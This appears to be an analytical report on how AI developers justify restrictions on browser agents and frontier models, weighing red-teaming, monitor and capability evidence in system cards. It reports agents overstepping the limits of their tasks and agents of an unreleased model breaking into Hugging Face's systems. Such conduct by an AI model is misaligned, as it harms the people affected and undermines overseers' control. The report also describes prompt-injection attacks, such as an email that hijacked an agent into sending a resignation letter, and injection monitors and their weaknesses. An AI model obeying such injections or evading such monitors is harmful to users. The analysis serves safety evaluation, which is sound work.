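The measures Anthropic says it took "in response" to the finding include new protections for users against prompt injection, which would do nothing to stop a willing spammer. Anthropic presumably had separate evidence about injections, but it combines the two problems in one sentence. So even when a developer directly says that a finding led to its safeguards, the finding may not support all of them.

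### Operator's refusals, confirmations and watch mode

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own browser, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains most of the agent's restrictions through a policy that sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. Operator had to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It had to refuse riskier tasks, including stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. On sensitive sites such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

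OpenAI red-teamed Operator in two rounds. Its staff first attacked a version without safeguards, and the company added initial protections based on what they found. Outside red teamers from twenty countries then tried to get around those protections, sometimes using mock websites and emails to avoid real harm. OpenAI writes that they found "key vulnerabilities" that informed further safeguards, and that it was "accordingly" releasing Operator to a limited group at first. OpenAI thus gives a reason for the limited release, but it doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the red teamers found or which ones led it to require a confirmation or a refusal.

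The best evidence for making an agent ask for confirmation before it does something like send an email comes from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 realistic tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

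On 607 tasks that called for confirmation, Operator asked for it 92% of the time on average. OpenAI writes that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't show how it reached this figure. If OpenAI inferred the reduction from how often Operator asks, it assumed that users notice nearly every error, but a confirmation doesn't protect someone who approves an email without checking the address.

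In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that Operator's confirmation rate had risen to 94% on the same test, and to 100% for financial transactions. If OpenAI ran each task once, the two-point gain on 607 tasks could easily be chance. In its July card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave different rates for the two versions of Operator, 90.8% and 92.1%. It didn't explain the change, though it noted that the test underestimates the true rate because it wrongly counts some confirmations as missing.

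OpenAI tuned the first version of Operator to be especially cautious, so it handled only 55% of legitimate requests properly on a standard test of over-refusal, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. On a test of agent tasks, the o3 version cut over-refusals from 30% to 13% while refusing at least as many harmful tasks. In a synthetic test, the original Operator refused 94% of the banking and other high-stakes tasks it was meant to refuse.

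OpenAI measured one safeguard against prompt injection separately, which Anthropic's launch post did not do. It used 31 scenarios in which attacks had succeeded against earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time without safeguards, 47% with instructions alone and 23% against the final model. As in Anthropic's test, some of the rates don't match whole numbers of cases (19 of 31 is 61%, and 20 is 65%), but three runs of each scenario would fit all three figures. The breakdown helps readers judge the instructions and the training, but not the restrictions, because it doesn't cover confirmations or watch mode.

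OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which pauses Operator when it detects a possible injection on the screen, caught that failure, and watch mode also covered it. Injections succeeded against the o3 version in 20% of the scenarios, and OpenAI described the monitor as the main layer of defence.

The monitor is the clearest example of a red-team finding leading to a fix. After discoveries in one session, OpenAI updated it and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. In the final test, it missed one of 77 injection attempts. However, OpenAI drew these attempts from red-teaming sessions and doesn't say whether they include the attacks it used for the update. If they do, the result shows that the monitor learned those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would recognise new ones.

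The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. At this rate, a 50-screen task has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A developer that wants to catch more attacks has to judge how many of these interruptions users will tolerate.

When OpenAI opened the underlying model to outside developers in March 2025, it limited access to selected customers for reasons including the risk of spam at scale and the greater damage a prompt injection could do outside a browser. It also cited the model's 38.1% score on OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, as a sign that the model was unreliable at such tasks. The score supports OpenAI's advice to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't justify any particular choice of customers.

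### ChatGPT agent and the claims in the press

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a research tool, connections to services such as Google Drive and a terminal for running code. It could therefore read private data in one place and send it out through another. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has a table of risks and safeguards like the one for GPT-4o, with two new restrictions. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers couldn't use an injection to steal what ChatGPT had stored about the user. It also limited the terminal's network access to requests that fetch images or certain datasets, such as official government data.

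VentureBeat reported that OpenAI disabled memory to prevent data leaks that red teamers had demonstrated, restricted the terminal to block weaknesses that researchers had exploited, and introduced watch mode in "direct response" to red-team attempts to steal data.

OpenAI doesn't make VentureBeat's claims in the card. It writes that several cybersecurity organisations tested for prompt injections and that their work "informed" its evaluations and safeguards. It withholds the attacks and the resulting changes to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. For memory, it names the threat but doesn't say that anyone carried out such an attack. VentureBeat may have been right about memory and the terminal, but readers can't confirm this from the card. Its claim about watch mode is doubtful, because Operator had the feature six months earlier and OpenAI describes it as a continuation.

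VentureBeat also presented some of the test results as improvements that followed the red team's discoveries. A higher score means the model resisted more attacks. The earlier scores are for a different product, the first version of Operator. The card's third column, for the o3 version of Operator, makes the progress look less impressive.

| Test in the visual browser | Operator, first version | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
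| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the product it was replacing on both tests of data theft. It failed a third of the tests in which an attacker told it to fetch private information. These results cover the model without the monitors, confirmations and other protections, so they aren't failure rates for the finished product. They are still the best published reason for turning memory off, but OpenAI doesn't cite them as one.

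Turning memory off also has an advantage over safeguards that rely on the model's behaviour. If the agent can't read stored memories, an attacker can't use it to steal them, however persuasive the prompt injection is. Developers don't need to measure an attack success rate to show this, and users can check whether the agent remembers anything. A confirmation, by contrast, works only when the model asks for it. ChatGPT agent asked in 91% of the relevant cases, and in at least 99.9% of the most critical ones, such as payments and high-stakes messages.

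ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. With so few tests, an agent with a true failure rate of about 30% could still pass them all.

Secrecy about working injections is reasonable, for the reasons Ahmad and colleagues give. But attackers would probably have gained little if OpenAI had written that a red teamer once extracted data from memory, because it had already closed off that route. Such a statement would have supported a plausible precaution with a claim about a specific event, which an outside auditor could have confirmed.

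The six questions give different results for the pilot and the two OpenAI products.

| Question | Claude in Chrome pilot | Operator | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the restriction exact? | Partly, with categories of site and examples of actions | Partly, with examples of tasks and sites | Yes for memory, mostly for the terminal |
| Is there a description of the finding? | One attack in detail | Five serious mistakes, few details of attacks | No, OpenAI withholds it |
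| Are there measurements, with samples and conditions? | Yes, but not the number of runs | Yes, with samples for the main tests | Yes, but mostly without samples |
| Is the residual risk clear? | 11.2%, in autonomous mode | 23% for the model alone, and one case of concern | Only for the model alone |
| Is there a reason for this restriction over others? | Only for the limit on access | Severity and ease of reversal | The threat that each limit addresses |
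| Can outsiders test it? | Yes for site blocks and confirmations | Yes for refusals and watch mode | Yes for memory and the terminal |

### The Atlas update

OpenAI was more direct about why it updated the agent in its Atlas browser in December 2025. It writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a new class of attacks "prompted" the update. OpenAI found these attacks by training a model to write injections and rewarding it when they worked. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, see how the browser agent would reason and act, and revise the draft. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email got it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

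OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. Readers know why OpenAI acted, but they can't tell how much the update helped because it published no attack success rate from before or after. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the search for attacks, because the attacking model had access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

In the update, OpenAI advised users to limit the agent themselves rather than adding a product restriction. It suggested keeping the agent logged out of accounts where possible and avoiding broad instructions, such as telling it to take whatever action is needed in an inbox. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

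### Dots and the argument from difficulty

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run all the time on their own cloud computers. They handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack, so they keep encountering text from strangers while nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model behind dots, covers the agents in an appendix. The appendix reports that automated tests produced no successful attacks, and it describes in prose the problems that human testers found.

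OpenAI ran two automated tests with a version of GPT-Red, its model for generating attacks, and no attack succeeded in either. In the first, each dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks, for a total of 16,600 attack emails over 100 runs. In the second, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time and revised it after seeing how the dot responded. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 of these attack chains.

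The 3/n rule gives different bounds for the second test depending on what counts as a trial. If all 2,638 attempts were independent, the highest success rate compatible with the result would be 3/2,638, or about 0.11%. But each chain contains about 26 attempts, most of them revisions of an earlier one. Although OpenAI gave the dot a fresh start each time, so it couldn't learn from earlier attacks, the attempts in a chain still share a target and a basic idea. If all the attempts in a chain would succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 trials, and the bound rises to 3/100, or 3%.

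The 3% figure is also more useful because it bounds how often a whole chain of attempts eventually succeeds, and an attacker who can revise an email will not stop after one failure. The bound holds however closely the attempts within a chain are related, as long as the chains are independent of one another. They may not be, because one attacking system produced them all. Similarly, in the bulk test, the bound is 0.02% per email if all 16,600 emails are independent and 3% per run if only the runs are.

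Neither bound covers attacks that GPT-Red wouldn't generate. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had already trained against similar attackers. Astra did less well against attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against it, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covered coding, tool use and computer use rather than dots, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat the zeros as a general measure of safety.

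The human testers found weaknesses that the automated tests had missed or hadn't covered. They posed as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents, and tried to hijack dots or extract data. Dots resisted many of these attempts, including hidden instructions and malicious attachments. But the early tests revealed problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for approval. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response and retested selected scenarios. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

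This is the most complete account in any of OpenAI's agent documents. It connects a finding to a particular restriction, includes a retest and explains the decision to launch. But it has no numbers, so readers don't know how many attacks succeeded or how many scenarios OpenAI retested. OpenAI also doesn't say how it chose the scenarios. If it reused the ones that had exposed the problems, the retest shows that the repairs worked on those scenarios, but new ones would test the policy better.

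Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI measures the effect of a confirmation policy by running the same models with and without one on office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. It had a much smaller effect on Astra, the newer model, cutting the rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks went from 4.3% to 4.5%. Because the comparison changes only the policy, readers can attribute the differences to it. But the policy for dots is different, and OpenAI reports no comparison of dots with and without it.

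OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remained at launch. It argues that deployment was still appropriate because attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. Security teams commonly rank weaknesses by how hard they are to exploit, since an attack that takes days to prepare for one victim threatens fewer people than one that anybody can copy.

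The argument is weaker for dots than it would be for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI advertises them as agents "built to handle everything", which encourages the kind of broad instructions it told Atlas users to avoid, so permissive prompts may be normal use rather than an obstacle to attackers. Even an unreliable attack that works once in 100 tries would succeed about 100 times if the attacker could reuse the preparation and send it to 10,000 dots. OpenAI's argument is much stronger if every victim needs a separate setup, but it doesn't say which kind of attack its testers found.

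Another result concerns persistence, the feature that sets dots apart. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without an explicit announcement. When it increased the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten, the share of samples in which a dot moderately overstepped its task rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of these cases was severe, but the result could have justified a limit on how long a dot works before it checks in with its user. OpenAI doesn't say whether it considered one.

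OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report when they approved the launch, but the published section on safeguards is a summary that leaves out details attackers might use. Without the number of successful attacks and the share that testers could reproduce, readers can't judge whether the remaining attacks were as difficult as OpenAI says.

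## Capability thresholds as grounds for limiting access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI changed the confirmation policy for dots because testers had seen the agents go wrong. But it limited what GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, will do in cybersecurity because Astra did so well on its tests.

### From a test score to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and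 while it is still developing a Critical one.

OpenAI links test results to restrictions through two internal reports. Staff first test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The automated tests have preset pass marks, called indicative thresholds. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how effective each safeguard has to be. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or changing the conditions of release, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

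An observed failure is simpler to address than a dangerous ability. When GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, OpenAI could add a classifier and test whether the imitation still got through. A dangerous ability stays in the model after developers add safeguards, so a restriction based on it has to last as long as the danger does and cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Readers therefore have to check whether the safeguards contain the ability as well as whether the model has it, because evidence that the ability exists doesn't show that the safeguards work.

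Precaution can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. One of the biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a pass mark of 80%. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports a raw score of 63.3%, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted every question Astra refused as correct, which raised the score to 90% and implies 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to get only ten of those right to pass, so OpenAI's assumption is reasonable, but the pass depends on it. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

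When a model crosses a threshold, the framework lets OpenAI choose refusals, monitoring, vetted access or some mixture, provided that its choice "sufficiently" minimises the risk. The Safety Advisory Group also considers what other companies' models already make possible.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later.

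A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defences.
2. It can devise and carry out a new strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

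OpenAI doesn't say outright which condition Astra met, but its plain-language explanation of the rating closely follows the first.

The automated tests separate Astra clearly from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and rated only High.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks | 100% | 81.7% |
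| ExploitBench, internal version | Do the same with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The perfect score is the least informative result in the table because OpenAI suspects that Astra learned about some of the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built the internal version to avoid this problem. The two scores aren't directly comparable because ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives partial credit, so the drop from 100% to 31.5% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found and exploited two that nobody had reported,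 which is much closer to what the first condition describes.

The most relevant evidence comes from two longer trials on real software, one on a web browser and one on the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

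These results cover two systems, but the condition requires "many". OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", and Irregular, an outside firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A strict reader could conclude that Astra fell just short of the first condition. In that case, OpenAI would have been too cautious, which is better than not being cautious enough. A Critical rating slows the company down and loses it customers, though it also publicizes how powerful the model is.

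OpenAI's account of the cyber tests gives no pass marks for the Critical level. Readers can see that Astra was far ahead of a model rated High, but not what score would have made that model Critical too. For biology, OpenAI lists four tests for the Critical level with a provisional pass mark for each, and Astra missed all four. On one of them, predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600.

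### What general users cannot do

OpenAI analysed three catastrophes that a malicious user might try to cause with Astra: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs, but it doesn't publish the answers. It also considered what Astra might do without a malicious user, such as attacking a live system on its own initiative.

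OpenAI's launch post, *Safety overview* (2026), says that Astra meets the threshold and that the company "accordingly" strengthened its protections. In the card, OpenAI adds that it updated its trusted access programme for the same reason. The rating is therefore a stated cause of these changes, in the same sense as in Anthropic's spam example, but with much more evidence behind it.

General users can't use Astra to run large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or to combine several exploits into a longer attack. If OpenAI considers an account risky, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. A separate monitor checks for actions that the user didn't authorise and can pause the task. People who need more access can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak. Its Daybreak Blue level reduces refusals for authorised defensive work. Individuals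 must verify their identity and turn on extra account security to use it.

OpenAI measured the effect by giving its models the kinds of tasks that defenders do. A proof-of-concept exploit, for example, shows that a flaw is actually dangerous, which helps a security team decide what to fix first.

| Share of requests completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
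| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |

The restriction on proof-of-concept exploits is close to a ban for general users. Astra completes about 2.4% of their requests for such exploits, compared with about 92% for users with Daybreak Blue. Few restrictions in system cards are quantified this clearly. Daybreak Blue users still face limits. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests made with that access, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the remaining blocks work.

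The rates are based on requests for help with defensive tasks, so a low rate under standard access partly reflects legitimate users being turned away. They don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. The closest figure for that comes from a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI designed to extract forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, so the finished product should do better.

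The Critical rating also accounts for less of the gap than it seems to. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, completed only 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access. With the move to Critical, that rate fell to 2.4%, and the rate for simulated attacks barely changed. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions, so the limits on Sol could have been looser at release. Most of the restriction on exploits therefore seems to predate Astra. The rating's clearer effects were a delayed release, the new monitor and a slower expansion of trusted access.

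That expansion had barely begun at launch. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The 92% figure therefore applies to a version of Astra that most defenders couldn't yet use. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including interruptions to long tasks unrelated to security.

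### The promise to publish the reasoning

OpenAI calls the card's account of Astra's safeguards a "public summary" of the internal Safeguards Report, so readers of the card do not see the report on which OpenAI based its decision to release Astra.

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised that for major deployments it would publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", the scope of its testing and the results in each area. For models above the High threshold, it also promised information about the safeguards. The same passage allows OpenAI to redact or summarise these disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. A summary is therefore consistent with the promise if it still includes the reasoning.

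The Astra card provides only part of what OpenAI's framework expects from a Safeguards Report, which should set out how severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the limitations are. The card covers the first two in considerable detail and acknowledges some limitations, for instance that the monitor may miss harmful actions or intervene too late. On the remaining risk, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards are sufficient but gives no estimate of that risk and no argument for why it is acceptable. It also doesn't state how effective each safeguard had to be, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% was well above the requirement or low enough that other safeguards had to compensate.

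Attackers would learn very little from a required refusal rate, or from a paragraph on why the company preferred a public release with blocks to a release for defenders only. Anthropic had chosen a defenders-only release five months earlier, so it was a real option.

In the framework, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical.

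In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new safety requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an incident in July rather than to a capability threshold. During a test, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

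Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the smaller-scale work counts as "further development" and whether the new requirements amount to a Critical standard. OpenAI leaves both questions open. Its post describes many safeguards but doesn't set out a general standard that a future Critical model would have to meet. A generous reading is that the company stopped the risky work, wrote the rules and started again, while a stricter one is that it kept developing a model that might be Critical before it had written the rules for Critical models.

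### Claude Opus 4 and the use of doubt

More than a year earlier, Anthropic had restricted a model on the basis of a capability threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards and security measures that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive ASL-3 protections.

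Anthropic turned on additional protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, though it had not concluded that the model needed them. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic judged this result too close to its danger level to dismiss, and kept the protections on while it continued to study the question.

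The resulting restriction was narrow. Anyone could use Opus 4, but classifiers blocked certain help with such weapons, and Anthropic tightened its security to make the model harder to steal. The evidence supports a limit like this quite well because the tests and the blocks concerned the same kind of weapon.

A rule that limits access when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out protects the public while evidence is still being gathered. This matters when the first proof of the capability could be a disaster. However, outsiders will find such a rule harder to check than one that requires evidence of the capability. The claim "Astra can exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser" would be false if the browser trial had failed, whereas "We cannot rule it out" describes the developer's own uncertainty and is consistent with a wide range of results. Outsiders can check the second claim if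 the developer says beforehand which result would remove the doubt.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a restriction that no rule required

In April 2026 Anthropic went much further with Claude Mythos Preview and did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered access to some organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

Anthropic reports in the card that, in its tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because the same skill helps defenders and attackers, Anthropic decided "based on these findings" to release the model to a few partners and prioritise defence. Anthropic links the finding to the restriction as directly as OpenAI does for Astra, and explains more fully why it chose that restriction. Giving access to the people who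 maintain the software lets them repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

Anthropic writes in a footnote that its decision to limit access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It assesses four risks under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It covers cyberattacks in a separate section, outside that assessment. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

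The footnote drew two opposite interpretations in a discussion on the forum LessWrong under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. One was that the policy had failed, because it didn't stop the release of a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for the public. A commenter replied that the footnote might mean only that the model posed a specific danger, hacking, that was different from those the policy was written for. The card fits the second interpretation better. But the first also has some merit, because a policy on catastrophic risk that doesn't cover the main reason for withholding a model leaves the decision to the company, and Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone the next day without breaking the policy.

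Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model to get a card under it. The company must still say whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it no longer assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) for each kind of risk. It puts more weight on an overall judgement, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publicly discuss how it changes the analysis.

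An overall judgement can include evidence that a pass mark leaves out, and pass marks had become less useful. Mythos Preview achieved top scores on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and on the opinions of staff who used the model, though it acknowledges that such opinions are "inherently subjective". The wording of the thresholds was also a problem. One threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" a capable team to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this threshold if it is read literally, because they make people more productive in general. It decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold as intended, and expects to revise the text. Its reading is sensible, but an outsider who checked the model against the published wording would have concluded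 that it had crossed the threshold.

Critics can test whether a company has met a written duty, but they could not test Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in the same way. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by a critic, argues that the company missed its own deadline for the discussion. The argument partly concerns when the model counts as publicly deployed. Others can examine the charge because the policy sets conditions on timing and the documents are dated.

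Anthropic also handles secrecy somewhat differently from OpenAI. It published a separate, partly redacted risk report on the danger that Mythos Preview might misuse its access inside an organisation. Anthropic writes that an internal team, its technical staff and some external reviewers may see the redacted text and will be asked whether the redactions are appropriate. The public still can't check anything directly, but someone outside the company can object if the redactions hide more than they should. Labelling a document a "public summary" doesn't give readers that assurance.

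### Claude Fable 5 and the split release

Anthropic's next model has two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to their joint system card. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

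Anthropic explains the split by citing the model's "powerful capabilities", not a policy requirement. The policy probably matters more to the biological half of the restriction than to the cybersecurity half. It covers risks from known biological weapons, and Anthropic had already applied blocking classifiers to Mythos Preview for that reason. For cybersecurity, the footnote about Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic was again using its own discretion, unless it had changed the policy in the meantime.

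Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resemble Astra's standard access and Daybreak Blue. Both companies sell a powerful model to the public with its most dangerous capabilities blocked, and give vetted users a less restricted version. OpenAI based its restrictions on a threshold with published conditions, while Anthropic relied mainly on its judgement of the specific model. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders more assurance because its framework requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model, so the company can't quietly drop the restriction while that rating stands. This assurance is limited because OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient.

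The six questions bring out the difference between the two cards that explain a cyber restriction at length.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the restriction exact? | Partly, with examples of blocked work | Yes, selected partners only, for cybersecurity only |
| Is there a description of the finding? | Yes, without product names | Yes, with more in a technical post |
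| Are there measurements, with samples and conditions? | Yes, but no pass marks for the cyber rating | Yes, in a section on cyber tests |
| Is the residual risk clear? | "Sufficiently" minimised, without an estimate | "Low" for catastrophic risks, largely by judgement |
| Is there a reason for this restriction over others? | Partly, defenders need access | Yes, to put defence first |
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes for ordinary refusals | Only that the public has no access |

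### Models without a card

Anthropic chose to publish a system card for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it did not make generally available. When a developer never releases a model, there may be no public record of its tests or of the reasons for withholding it.

An unreleased model can still do harm. Axios noted in August that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. Both companies have also taken precautions before letting their own staff use a new model widely. Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, because it feared damage to its systems. OpenAI put Astra through mandatory tests and a period of restricted use before it let more of its staff use the model for coding. The public learned of these internal limits from the two system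 cards.

The existing promises only partly cover unreleased models. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to address all its models at the time of publication, which could include ones that only its staff use. OpenAI's framework requires the company to test significant agents even if it deploys them only internally, but its promise to publish results is limited to "major deployments", and OpenAI doesn't say whether an internal deployment can be one. OpenAI's 7 August announcement about Astra shows that a company can warn the public about a model's abilities before release. But OpenAI was already preparing to release Astra to customers, and it has made no clear promise to give such a warning about a model it doesn't plan to release.

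## Google's residual-risk assessments and model cards

OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient, but it didn't publish a standard for how much risk could remain. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

### Five steps from risk to acceptance

Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April, relies on capability thresholds that Google calls Critical Capability Levels. The process has five steps.

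1. **Identify the risk.** Google looks for ways a model could cause severe harm. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misaligned models.
2. **Assess it without safeguards.** Before a new model's first outside release, staff test how close it is to each critical level. An alert threshold sits slightly below the level and warns that a model may reach it before the next full assessment.
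3. **Apply safeguards.** These include security against theft of the model, refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts and checks on users' identity.
4. **Assess the residual risk.** Staff test how well the safeguards hold. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable.
5. **Decide whether to accept it.** Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable.

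Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks.

Many models never get a residual-risk assessment, because Google deems a model's risk acceptable without one if the model reaches neither kind of level. In cybersecurity, a model that passes the alert threshold may therefore need only a "response plan". Most plans will include safeguards, but a plan may include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

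When Google assesses misuse risk, it weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar misuse has occurred and what other public models can do. Considering other companies' models is reasonable up to a point, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if two developers with equally dangerous models reason this way, each can cite the other's release to justify its own.

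### Who accepts the risk

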